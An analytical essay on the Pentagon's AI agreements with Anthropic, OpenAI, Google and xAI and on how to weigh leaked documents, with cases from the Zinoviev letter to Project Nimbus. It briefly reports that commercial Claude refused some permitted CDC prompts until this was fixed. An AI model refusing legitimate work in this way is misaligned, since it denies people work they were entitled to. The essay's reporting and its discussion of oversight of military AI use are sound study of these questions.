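A second conflict, over whether Anthropic objected to a military operation, is harder to resolve. In February, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. According to Asianet Newsable, the Washington opinion describes an Anthropic executive raising concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas mission, which alarmed both the department and a contractor that supplied Anthropic's software. Asking worried questions about an operation isn't quite the same as objecting to it, but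 an outsider would need to read the messages to know which the executive did.

News reports have also given conflicting impressions of who won. Asianet Newsable said that Lin's ruling kept the ban lifted for now. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that her permanent injunction covers only one designation. The other remains in force, so defence contractors must still comply with orders to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. By 13 November, Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

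The Washington ruling also affects what other developers can safely promise. A company that trains its model to respect a published limit on military use now risks a designation like Anthropic's, even if it acts openly and in good faith. Lin's ruling gives some protection to companies that criticise the government in public, but a trial court in California can't overrule the D.C. Circuit. A cautious developer might promise less, or word its promises so that they never conflict with what the government wants.

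### The contract pages

The Intercept published its findings from more than 400 pages on 8 September. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had helped it with the lawsuit. The outlet has also been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, which it discloses in its coverage. The OpenAI suit may have influenced which details the coverage emphasises, but it gives less reason to doubt the pages themselves, which came from the government.

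The pages show that the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI involved much more than buying software. All four companies agreed to give the Pentagon feedback on its AI strategy and could receive briefings on military missions and threats in return. They also agreed to forecast the risks of future models and take part in simulated scenarios with officials. Google was to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. The official announcements had mentioned little of this.

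Some of these terms affect whether outsiders should trust the arrangement. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they forecast the risks of their own products. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that the companies know their next models better than anyone else does. Both points can be right, and the public couldn't have discussed either without the text.

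Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that the documents cast doubt on the companies' red lines because the companies had agreed to work on "autonomous systems". This is weaker evidence, because the phrase appears in a list of broad areas for improving models and also covers systems that are not weapons, such as self-driving supply trucks.

One document, a contract dated 27 February, covers OpenAI's move onto classified networks. OpenAI's public post had presented its engineers as a safeguard because they would be "in the loop". The contract confirms that company engineers will be involved, but describes them as helping government staff install and use the system. It also allows OpenAI to send them to "warfighting support settings", including combat commands. The same people could do both jobs, but an engineer isn't an independent monitor if their task is to make the system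 useful to a commander.

The document also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out entirely. In February, OpenAI described a right to run classifiers, and this section might contain it. The section might equally describe how the Pentagon supervises the system and give OpenAI no such right. The heading shows only that the parties agreed on something about oversight.

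The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents about Google and xAI. However, it was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, so it was comparing OpenAI's newer agreement with older ones from the other two companies. The missing section therefore does not show that Google and xAI accepted less oversight. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 1 May that the Pentagon had made further agreements for classified networks that spring, including ones with Nvidia and with SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. It was unclear which products these contracts included. Hegseth's memorandum makes it likely that they contain an "any lawful use" clause, but it does not indicate what exceptions the companies obtained.

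### "Minimal refusal rates"

The most disputed page comes from an amended version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003. In it, the Pentagon asks for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that rarely decline military requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) sets out the evidence that OpenAI agreed to this. A separate page, which both OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts and had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the documents it received is marked as a draft.

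The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon whether this was the final text, and the lawyer confirmed that it was the signed and executed version. The Intercept then contacted OpenAI. Hours after giving the confirmation, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard it because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The lawyer later said that the document was not the final version. The government gave no date for releasing the correct one.

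Evans, the OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'". He said the department had proposed the phrase in an earlier draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested there had been "stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the signed contract. He also said he would look into how the document had passed review, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI*.

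OpenAI's denial is broader than the department's. TechRadar reports that a department representative said the phrase does not appear in any *active* contract. That would still be true if the parties had signed a contract containing the phrase on 6 February and removed the phrase on 27 February. OpenAI's denial rules this out, because Evans said the company had never agreed to such language. Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on OpenAI for the claim that the phrase was only ever a proposal.

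The signature page is evidence that the parties signed some version of P00003 on 6 February, but it is a separate document and doesn't establish which version. Negotiators can exchange several drafts under one amendment number before they sign the last, so an official who searched for that number could easily have attached the wrong file. The lawyer's confirmation may also have added little, if the lawyer was relying on the same file that the Pentagon had sent to The Intercept.

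The timing of the withdrawal fits both accounts. OpenAI may have noticed a real mistake as soon as it saw the page, or it may have pressed the Pentagon to disown an embarrassing clause. The page seems somewhat more likely to have been a draft, because OpenAI's denial was specific, and releasing the signed page would expose it if it were false. But The Intercept had good reason to treat the document as final, given what it had requested and what the lawyer first told it.

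Both sides' accounts agree that the Pentagon asked for a "minimal refusal" model, as Biddle's headline claims. That claim doesn't depend on who signed what. The meaning of the request is less certain. Khlaaf thinks that "minimal refusal" probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards, but the military may only have wanted fewer mistaken refusals. The California order says that in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The surrounding text might show which reading is right, but the government blacked out much of the page.

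If OpenAI did sign an agreement containing the phrase on 6 February, its 28 February post would look much worse. In that post, the company said it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work, and that it wasn't providing models with "guardrails off". A low refusal rate wouldn't necessarily contradict those statements, but readers would have wanted to know about the clause.

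No corrected version seems to have become public since September. OpenAI presumably has a signed copy, and it published other clauses within a day of the February agreement. It may need the Pentagon's consent to publish more, however. If a register had held the signed text, people could have used it to settle the question without relying on either party's word. The main claims about these agreements currently stand as follows.

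| Claim | Document | Who disputes it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract bars surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Sentences that OpenAI published on 2 March | Critics doubt that anyone can enforce it; Axios's sources said it was then unsigned | The signed amendment, with its date and definitions |
| OpenAI's contract bars the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons | Excerpt of 28 February, which applies only where human control is already required | Critics who expected a weaker limit than the red line | The full clause, and the version of Pentagon policy it refers to |
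| OpenAI's agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's | OpenAI's post | Observers who suspected that its safeguards were weaker | OpenAI's contract beside both the one Anthropic signed and the one it refused |
| OpenAI can check how the military uses its models | OpenAI's post; the blacked-out "System Oversight" section | Nobody directly, but outsiders can't confirm it | The parts of that section that say who monitors use and what happens after a breach |
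| OpenAI agreed to "minimal refusal rates" | P00003 and the signature page of 6 February | OpenAI and the Pentagon | The complete P00003 that the parties signed |
| Anthropic's restrictions made it a supply-chain risk | The Pentagon's two designations | Anthropic, Judge Lin under one statute, and Judge Henderson in dissent under the other | A final ruling on Anthropic's challenge, for the legal question; the messages about the overseas mission, for part of the factual one |

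## How much can be inferred from a leaked document

A single signed page would settle several of the disputes about the Pentagon agreements, and such a page might leak. Suppose a journalist is emailed a page that seems to come from the hypothetical testing agreement. One clause lets the developer end the government's 30 days of access early whenever testing would delay a launch. If the page is authentic, the government has little assurance of getting the full 30 days.

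Four problems could make that conclusion wrong. The leaker may have picked the page because it looked bad, from an otherwise reassuring file (*selection*). The page may depend on something the leaker didn't have, such as an annex that requires the government's consent (*incompleteness*). It may come from a draft, and the government may have removed the clause before signing (*wrong version*). Or someone may have invented or changed the text (*forgery or alteration*).

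Forgery and selective leaking need different remedies. Proving that a page is authentic doesn't show what was left out, and reading the whole file doesn't help if someone forged part of it. People can also misread a page that has neither fault, as some did with the National Security Agency's PRISM slides in 2013.

### When the leaker chooses the page

Almost any large file contains something that looks bad, so a leaker who goes looking for a damaging document will usually find one. Suppose a reader initially thinks an agreement is equally likely to be benign or harmful. The file on it holds 20 documents, each with a 10 percent chance of looking damaging if the agreement is benign and a 50 percent chance if it is harmful. A journalist then publishes one damaging document from the file.

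A reader might treat this document as a random draw. A random document would look damaging for 10 of 100 benign agreements and 50 of 100 harmful ones. Of the 60 documents that look damaging, 50 would come from harmful agreements, so the reader would be 83 percent confident that this agreement is harmful.

But the leaker read all 20 documents and looked for a damaging one. The chance that a benign file contains none is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so the leaker would find one in about 88 of 100 benign files, and in practically all of 100 harmful files. If the two kinds of agreement are equally common to begin with, the reader should be only 100/188, or about 53 percent, confident that this one is harmful, up from 50 percent before the leak.

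| Documents the leaker searched | Chance of finding a damaging one if the agreement is benign | Chance if it is harmful | Reader's confidence that it is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 83% |
| 5 | 41% | 97% | 70% |
| 20 | 88% | Almost 100% | 53% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 50% |

The calculation treats each document as independent. In a real file, ten emails in one thread may all be good or all be bad, so a file of 20 documents might provide only about as much evidence as five independent ones.

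The inference also depends on how many documents the leaker publishes and why the leaker stopped there. If the leaker set out to find five damaging documents and succeeded, the reader should be 96 percent confident that the agreement is harmful, because more than 99 percent of harmful files contain at least five and only about 4 percent of benign files do. If the leaker instead published every damaging document in the file, and there were exactly five, the reader's confidence should fall to 32 percent. A harmful file would contain about ten on average and a benign one about two, and five fits the benign file better. The same five documents can therefore support opposite conclusions, and a reader usually doesn't know how large the file was or what the leaker left in it.

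Selection matters much less when a benign file would rarely contain such a document. If one document in 1,000 is that bad in a benign file, and one in 20 in a harmful file, a leaker searching 20 documents would find at least one such document in 2 percent of benign files and 64 percent of harmful ones. The reader should then be 97 percent confident that the file is harmful, almost the same as if the document had been drawn at random.

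If someone claims only that the signed agreement contains the launch clause, the signed page proves it, however the leaker chose that page. The leaker's selection misleads people who also infer that the rest of the agreement is just as weak, or that the developer often uses the clause. For a claim about one clause, it matters more whether the page is genuine and whether anyone signed it.

### Drafts and signed texts

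Negotiating drafts contain many terms that the parties never agree to. In 2011, a leaked American proposal for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, would have required member countries to grant patents on surgical methods. The text that the countries signed in 2016 let them refuse such patents. Readers of that leak knew it was one side's proposal, but a draft without a label is harder to interpret. The government says the "minimal refusal rates" page in amendment P00003 to OpenAI's Pentagon agreement was an unlabeled draft.

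Doubt about the version makes the evidence in the example weaker still. Suppose three in ten documents in the file are drafts that the parties later abandoned. Drafts contain opening demands, so let 30 percent of them look damaging whether the final agreement is benign or harmful. The share of all documents that look damaging is then

- for a benign agreement, 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%
- for a harmful agreement, 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44%

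A reader who sees a document picked at random, and finds it damaging, is now 73 percent confident that the agreement is harmful, down from 83 percent. If the leaker searched all 20 documents for a damaging one, the reader's confidence is now 51 percent, down from 53 percent.

A leaker who looks for the most alarming page is also more likely to pick a draft. Drafts make up 30 percent of the file, but in a benign file they account for 9 of every 16 damaging documents. Even a well-meaning leaker may therefore release a clause that one side had already rejected.

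### Forged and altered leaks

In October 1924, Britain's first Labour government had lost a vote in Parliament and was facing an election on the 29th. Four days before the election, the *Daily Mail* reported on a letter that Grigori Zinoviev, head of the Communist International in Moscow, had supposedly sent to British communists. The headline was "Civil War Plot by Socialists' Masters". Engelsberg Ideas' *The enduring mystery of the Zinoviev Letter* describes the letter as probably a forgery, and as indisputably leaked by right-wing interests to attack Labour. It also argues that the Conservatives would have won anyway, so the letter may have done more to humiliate Labour than to change the result.

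The Communist International sent many letters like the Zinoviev letter, so someone judging it by its content alone would have had little reason to reject it. But forgeries were also common. The Spectator's *Did the notorious Zinoviev letter ever exist?* (2018) mentions that the Soviet regime sponsored some, while fraudsters sold others to whichever intelligence service or newspaper would pay. People should therefore have given more weight to doubts about the letter's origin than to its plausible content. According to an article reposted by History News Network, Desmond Morton, a British intelligence officer, received it from an agent in Riga. The official file contains a copy, The National Archives' *Letter from Grigori Zinoviev, to the Communist Party of GB (copy)* (1924), and a member of Parliament later asked the Foreign Office to search for the original.

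The Foreign Office had also protested to the Soviet envoy about the letter on 24 October, the day before the *Mail*'s story. The officials were relying on the same text, so their protest added no independent evidence that Zinoviev had written it, though it must have looked like confirmation to newspaper readers.

University of Warwick's *Russia and the British voter* describes a telegram from Zinoviev, which British trade unionists received on 26 October, calling the letter a crude forgery and an "election manoeuvre". He was probably right, but few British voters would have believed him over their own Foreign Office, and there was little time to check with the vote three days away.

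An altered document can be harder to detect than an invented one, because most of it is real. The best-documented case appears in *Tainted Leaks* (2017), a report by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. On 7 October 2016, the journalist David Satter, a critic of the Russian government, typed his password into a fake Google page. About two weeks later, CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacktivist group, published several documents from his email.

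Citizen Lab found no sign of changes in most of the documents CyberBerkut published. The exception was Satter's report on a project at Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government. The original listed 14 articles from the project, and CyberBerkut's version listed 24. Nearly all the added articles were real but unrelated to the project. Most were about corruption around President Putin, and several were by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Whoever altered the report also removed references to Radio Liberty, which made a single broadcaster's project look like a secret American campaign to pay Putin's critics. Russian state media reported it as evidence of a CIA plot.

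The researchers could prove the changes because Satter gave them the original. Without it they would have had little evidence, since CyberBerkut had posted the report as screen captures, which don't preserve a file's metadata. In an earlier case, CyberBerkut had altered documents stolen from the Open Society Foundations to make the foundations appear to fund Navalny's organisation. A different website later released unaltered copies of some of the same documents, so anyone could compare the two versions. The alterations also contained small mistakes, such as a sum of money in a column meant for dates.

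Genuine documents in a leak make an altered one more convincing, but they don't show that it is authentic. If someone has altered one of 50 leaked documents, a journalist who checks five at random has a 10 percent chance of checking the altered one. Checking the documents that support the main accusation makes more sense, because a forger would have had the most reason to change those.

### What was missing from the leaked cables

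In November 2010 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents, began releasing more than 250,000 US diplomatic cables, which were messages between American embassies and the State Department. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, had copied them from a government network. Few leaks provide better evidence, because the cables were genuine and numerous, but they were still a small and uneven part of what American diplomats had written.

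Gill and Spirling (2015), in *Estimating the Severity of the WikiLeaks U.S. Diplomatic Cables Disclosure*, estimated how small a share of the cables had leaked. The government didn't publish the total number of cables, but each cable had a serial number. This let them estimate the total with the method Allied statisticians used in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured tanks.

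Suppose nine cables have leaked from one embassy in one year, and the highest has the number 180. The leaked numbers are about 20 apart on average, so the series probably continues for about another 20 after the highest one. The standard formula gives

180 × (1 + 1/9) − 1 = 199

so about 4.5 percent of the embassy's cables have leaked. This assumes that every serial number was equally likely to leak. Gill and Spirling compared three versions of the method, along with another that also used the cables' dates. They estimated that about 5 percent of all cables from the period had leaked, though the share varied a lot between embassies and years.

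That variation can mislead anyone who counts leaked cables. If 20 percent of the cables leaked from one embassy and 1 percent from another, the first country will seem to have received far more American attention, even if both embassies wrote equally often.

The 5 percent figure measures the size of the leak but not how the leaked cables differed from the rest. A random 5 percent would be an excellent sample, but this one wasn't random because it came from a system for sharing information between agencies. Common Dreams' *US cables leak sparks global diplomatic crisis* (2010) explains that embassies used the system for selected dispatches that officials considered moderately secret but suitable for other agencies to read. *#cablegate*, a news story from the time, adds that the leak contained no top secret documents because they weren't available through that system.

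Gill and Spirling (2014), in *Dimensions of Diplomacy*, counted the classifications of about 164,000 leaked cables from 2005 onward:

| Classification | Leaked cables | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top secret | 0 | 0% |
| Secret | 10,195 | 6% |
| Confidential | 87,270 | 53% |
| Unclassified | 66,493 | 41% |

Someone who searched all of these cables and found no evidence of a covert operation would learn little about whether one took place, since officials would have discussed it elsewhere. A leak of AI agreements could have a similar gap. If it came from a shared drive at the Commerce Department, it might contain every memorandum with a developer but none of the classified annexes. A reader might then conclude that the government tests models for fewer things than it does.

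Editors made a further selection. WikiLeaks had given the cables to five newspapers, which planned to print extracts from the most significant ones, according to a Guardian article quoted in emptywheel's *WikiLeaks cable dump goes live* (2010). Deccan Herald's *WikiLeaks once again exposes US* reports that the first batch on WikiLeaks' own site contained 220 cables, some redacted to protect diplomats' sources. That is fewer than one in 1,000 of the leaked cables. Choosing the most significant cables is sensible journalism, but it meant that anyone who judged American diplomacy by the first week's coverage was relying on its most dramatic moments.

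### Whether silence means bad news

If a developer doesn't publish its agreement or respond to a leak, it is natural to suspect that it has something to hide. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom formalized this suspicion in separate papers in 1981. Their argument is known as *unravelling*.

Suppose many developers have military contracts, and the strength of each contract's safeguards is a number from 0 to 100, with every number equally common. A developer can publish its contract or stay silent, but it can't publish a fake. If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume an average score of 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Once those have published, the silent ones average 25, so every developer above 25 gains by publishing. This continues until only the very worst are silent. A reader who understands this can infer from silence alone that a contract has no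 real safeguards.

According to course notes from Duke University (2025), this result assumes that the company always has the information, that outsiders know it does, and that disclosure costs nothing. AI agreements don't fit these assumptions well. A developer that publishes a military contract may annoy its customer and help its rivals. Outsiders also can't tell whether a silent developer is free to publish, because the agreement may forbid it or the text may be classified.

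This second kind of doubt is enough to stop the unravelling. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers keep quiet even about facts that wouldn't help a competitor. One of his answers is that investors can't be sure the manager knows anything, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

A developer that isn't allowed to publish plays the same role as Dye's uninformed manager. In the example, suppose half the developers are free to publish and half aren't, whatever their safeguards are like. Let *t* be the score that outsiders assume when a developer is silent. Every free developer above *t* publishes and every one below it stays silent, so *t* has to equal the average score of everyone who is silent. Writing *x* for *t*/100, this gives

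*x*² + 2*x* − 1 = 0

and *x* is about 0.41. Outsiders should therefore lower their estimate of a silent developer's safeguards from 50 to 41, not to zero.

| Share of developers free to publish | Score a reader should infer from silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 49 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 100% | 0 |

Silence is strong evidence only if nearly everyone is free to speak, so a law that allowed developers to publish their own agreements, without requiring them to, would make their silence more informative.

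The example assumes that whether a developer is forbidden to publish is unrelated to how good its safeguards are. But developers negotiate their own nondisclosure terms, and a developer with weak safeguards has less reason to resist a ban on publication. Silence is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of weak safeguards than these figures indicate.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the other players weren't suspicious enough when they were told nothing. The informed players correctly predicted, on average, how the others would react, and they withheld more when they expected silence to work.

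The problem appeared when players didn't get repeated feedback. In a laboratory, an experimenter can tell players after each round what the other side was hiding. People who follow AI agreements rarely get such feedback, because most of the texts stay secret for years. A developer may therefore be right to expect that staying silent will do it little harm.

A leak can change the developer's incentives. Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* extends Dye's model to cases where investors learn bad news from another source. If the truth is less bad than investors now fear, a manager who had kept quiet gains by revealing it. Similarly, if the page with the launch clause makes the agreement look worse than it is, the developer has a reason to publish the signed version, and its failure to do so is more suspicious than its silence before the leak. That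 inference is still weak if the government can block publication. Replying to the leak also proves that the company had the information all along, which is awkward for it.

### The appeal of a secret document

Readers may also give a leaked document too much weight simply because someone tried to hide it. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments that tested this using American foreign policy. In one, people gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, people rated the information in government documents as higher quality when the researchers presented the documents as secret.

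In The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers described one of the experiments, in which people read two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. Both had become public through FOIA, so the researchers could label them secret or public without inventing anything. People rated the same information as more accurate and reliable when it was labeled secret. They also tended to think a decision was wiser if it was based on information labeled secret.

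This is partly reasonable, since governments do classify some of their best intelligence, and an official may be more honest in private than in a press release. But people in these studies were reacting to the label, and the content didn't justify the difference. The experiments also didn't test leaks. The drama of a leak might make people trust a document more, or they might distrust it because of who released it.

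The leaked cables provide some evidence about what a secrecy marking means. Gill and Spirling paired each restricted cable with an unclassified one from the same embassy and on the same subjects, then looked for the words that best told them apart. The restricted cables stood out more for describing private meetings with foreign officials than for naming particular weapons or threats. Diplomats also restricted cables on arms control more often than cables on travel. But much of the secrecy protected the confidentiality of conversations, including mundane ones.

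The same is probably true of many AI agreements. A page may be marked "confidential" because it reveals a dangerous capability, or because a company lawyer puts the word on every page. The working paper is preliminary and about diplomats, so it can't show how often either happens at an AI company.

### Checking a leaked page

The journalist with the launch clause can start by asking where the page came from. A digital file may record when someone created or edited it, although people can fake this too. A photograph or screenshot removes most of that evidence. It also helps to know how many people handled the page before it reached the journalist, and whether the source could have had access to it. A person on the developer's testing team would plausibly have the signed agreement, while someone in its press office might have only a draft of the announcement.

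Corroboration is useful only if it is independent. Two newspapers that received the same file count as one source, as the Foreign Office and the *Daily Mail* did in 1924. A second copy from the government's side would be much better evidence, because a forger would have had to deceive or recruit people in both organisations. The journalist can also look for consequences. If the clause is real and the developer has used it, at least one model should have launched before its 30 days were over, and a tester might remember that.

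A spokesperson who calls a leaked page "misleading" or "out of context" hasn't denied that the parties signed it. A statement that the signed agreement doesn't contain the leaked clause could be proved false, so it deserves more weight, though how much more depends on whether anyone will ever be able to check it.

Suppose a developer that never agreed to the leaked clause issues a specific denial 90 percent of the time. If the signed text may soon come out, a developer that did agree might risk a false denial only 30 percent of the time. A reader who began with even odds should then be 75 percent confident that a denial is true. If the text is certain to stay secret, lying is safer, and perhaps 80 percent of guilty developers would deny the clause, so the reader should be only 53 percent confident. A duty to register the text would help innocent developers by giving people a reason to believe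 their denials.

The journalist can judge whether the page is complete by looking for references to other text. The launch clause might depend on a definition of "delay" on another page, or begin with "subject to Annex B". Numbering can also reveal gaps. If a leaked file contains amendments 2, 5 and 9, at least six others probably exist, and any of them could have removed the clause. A signature page helps only if something ties it to the rest of the text, such as page numbers or initials on every sheet.

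The journalist should also ask what the source wants. A tester who thinks the government is being cheated, a rival developer and a foreign intelligence service might all send the same page. The page can be accurate whatever the source's motive, but the motive affects which other pages the source would leave out. The tester might hand over the whole agreement if asked, whereas the rival would have a reason to refuse. Publishers have interests too, since an alarming clause attracts more readers than an ordinary one. A publisher can partly address this concern by posting the full document and stating how many others it received.

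Government officials often pass on secrets anonymously with their superiors' approval, and to a reader this looks just like a leak. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two survey experiments on nationally representative samples that such disclosures can increase public support for using military force, because people infer that the policy will succeed. An agency that wanted to reassure people about AI testing could similarly show a reporter one impressive test result and withhold the failures.

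## Whether leaks change what companies and governments do

A leaked document can change nothing even if it is authentic, complete and signed. To judge a leak's effect, we have to compare what the parties did afterwards with what they would have done anyway, which usually requires some guessing. The cases closest to AI agreements involve technology companies that sell to armies and intelligence agencies. In some cases the company gave something up within weeks or months, and in others it carried on as before.

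### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to help the Pentagon's Project Maven analyse drone footage with AI. Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract* mentions internal documents that show Google trying to keep its role quiet. News of the contract came out in March 2018 and immediately set off protests, according to The Intercept (2019). Several employees resigned and about 4,000 signed a letter asking Google to leave the project. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. A week later Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

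Nobody disputed that the contract existed, but accounts of its importance differed. Google called its work "nonoffensive" and said the contract was worth about $9 million and mostly involved open-source software, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes it as part of Greene's major push to sell cloud services to the government. Both accounts can be true, because Google gave up a small contract that it had hoped would lead to larger ones.

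The evidence for why Google decided not to renew its Maven contract is unusually good because Greene reportedly explained the decision herself. *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (Boing Boing, 2018) quotes Gizmodo's account of a staff meeting where she said Google wouldn't choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company. The account comes from three unnamed people, but no other explanation fits the timing as well. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) also attributes the decision to the internal protest.

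But the concession was limited. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019, and The Intercept (2018) reported that it had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts. The Pentagon continued the project without Google. Palantir, an American defence contractor, later built the current Maven system, which helps choose targets, according to the Israeli news site Ynet's *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה*. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. The leak therefore kept Google away from some kinds of military work for less than seven years, and there is little sign that it changed what the military did.

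### The PRISM slides

On 6 June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published slides that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied. The slides described a surveillance programme called PRISM and named nine companies, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and Facebook. One slide referred to collection "directly from the servers" of the companies. Many readers concluded that the NSA could search the companies' machines whenever it liked. The companies denied giving the NSA direct access.

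The slides were genuine, but that reading of them was mostly wrong. According to a 2014 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, the government chose identifiers, such as the email address of a foreigner abroad, and sent them to the company, which then had to hand over the communications to and from those addresses. Another slide contrasted PRISM with tapping fibre-optic cables, so "directly" probably just meant that the data came from the companies rather than from cables, a distinction NSA employees would have understood but newspaper readers had no reason to know.

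The companies wanted to prove that the government asked for less than people feared, but secrecy rules stopped them from giving figures. Within about a week, Facebook and Microsoft got permission to publish totals that combined ordinary police requests with national security ones. Google refused because combined totals would have been less informative than the reports it already published. Several companies went to the secret court that oversees this surveillance, and in January 2014 the Justice Department agreed to let them report national security requests separately, in broad ranges. A misreading of the slides may have contributed to more disclosure by giving the companies an accusation to rebut.

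The Snowden leaks probably accelerated the spread of encryption, which had other causes as well. Gmail had encrypted users' connections by default since 2010. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported, based on a Snowden document, that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data as it travelled between Google's and Yahoo's own data centres. Encrypting those links would defeat this. Yahoo announced in November that it would do so, while Google had already started and sped up its work. The companies also had foreign customers to reassure. People often credit the earlier PRISM disclosure too, but that is less convincing because a company that can decrypt its users' messages still has to hand them over when the government orders it to.

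The law changed just as unevenly. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which a different leaked document had exposed. But Congress left PRISM's legal basis in place and renewed it in 2018 and 2024. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could obtain it. In October 2015 the EU's top court went further than Congress in one respect, striking down the main agreement that allowed such transfers. Companies switched to other legal grounds and kept sending data.

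### One customer and two kinds of contract

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the regional outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, 50 days after the report, it said it had disabled some of the storage and AI services the unit used. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) confirms the date of that announcement.

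In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had looked only at its own business records because it had promised customers not to look at their data. An outside law firm later worked under the same limit, so neither could confirm what the recordings contained or how the army used them.

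Smith also thanked the *Guardian*, because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its privacy commitments. Microsoft's standard terms already banned the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but without the leak the company had little chance of detecting a breach. Employees had been protesting for months, and in May 2025 Microsoft had said a review found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. The protests alone hadn't produced the September decision, so the new facts probably mattered.

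Microsoft had other reasons to act. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the company feared legal trouble in Europe because some of the servers were there. Protesters had also interrupted its developer conference in May and entered Smith's office in August. These pressures are hard to separate from the leak, because a regulator is much more likely to ask about data in the Netherlands after a newspaper reports on it.

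The decision probably did not interrupt the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first story, according to the *Guardian* text reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft also kept supplying other products to the ministry.

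The consequences inside Microsoft lasted longer. The head of its Israeli office left in May 2026, after an internal investigation into how open the office had been with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that by June the outside review had ended and Microsoft had announced an anonymous channel for staff concerns and stricter checks before it signs deals with security agencies. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties* relays a report that the ministry would probably renew its main Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale, and that some of the ministry's systems had already moved to Amazon and Google.

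Amazon and Google had signed a contract that made a response like Microsoft's much harder. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021, they supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including the army. In October 2025 the *Guardian* and its partners reported on leaked finance ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. The Wire, which republished the investigation, describes two unusual terms, one of which forbids the companies to restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms of service. If they cut Israel off, they face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

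The other term applies when a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company must then send a coded payment within 24 hours. The amount is the country's dialling code followed by zeros, for example 1,000 shekels for the United States and 3,900 for Italy. If the company thinks even this would reveal too much, it pays 100,000 shekels instead. The Israeli officials noted that their demands "might collide" with American law. Amazon and Google denied evading their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law was baseless. Neither company said whether it had ever sent such a payment.

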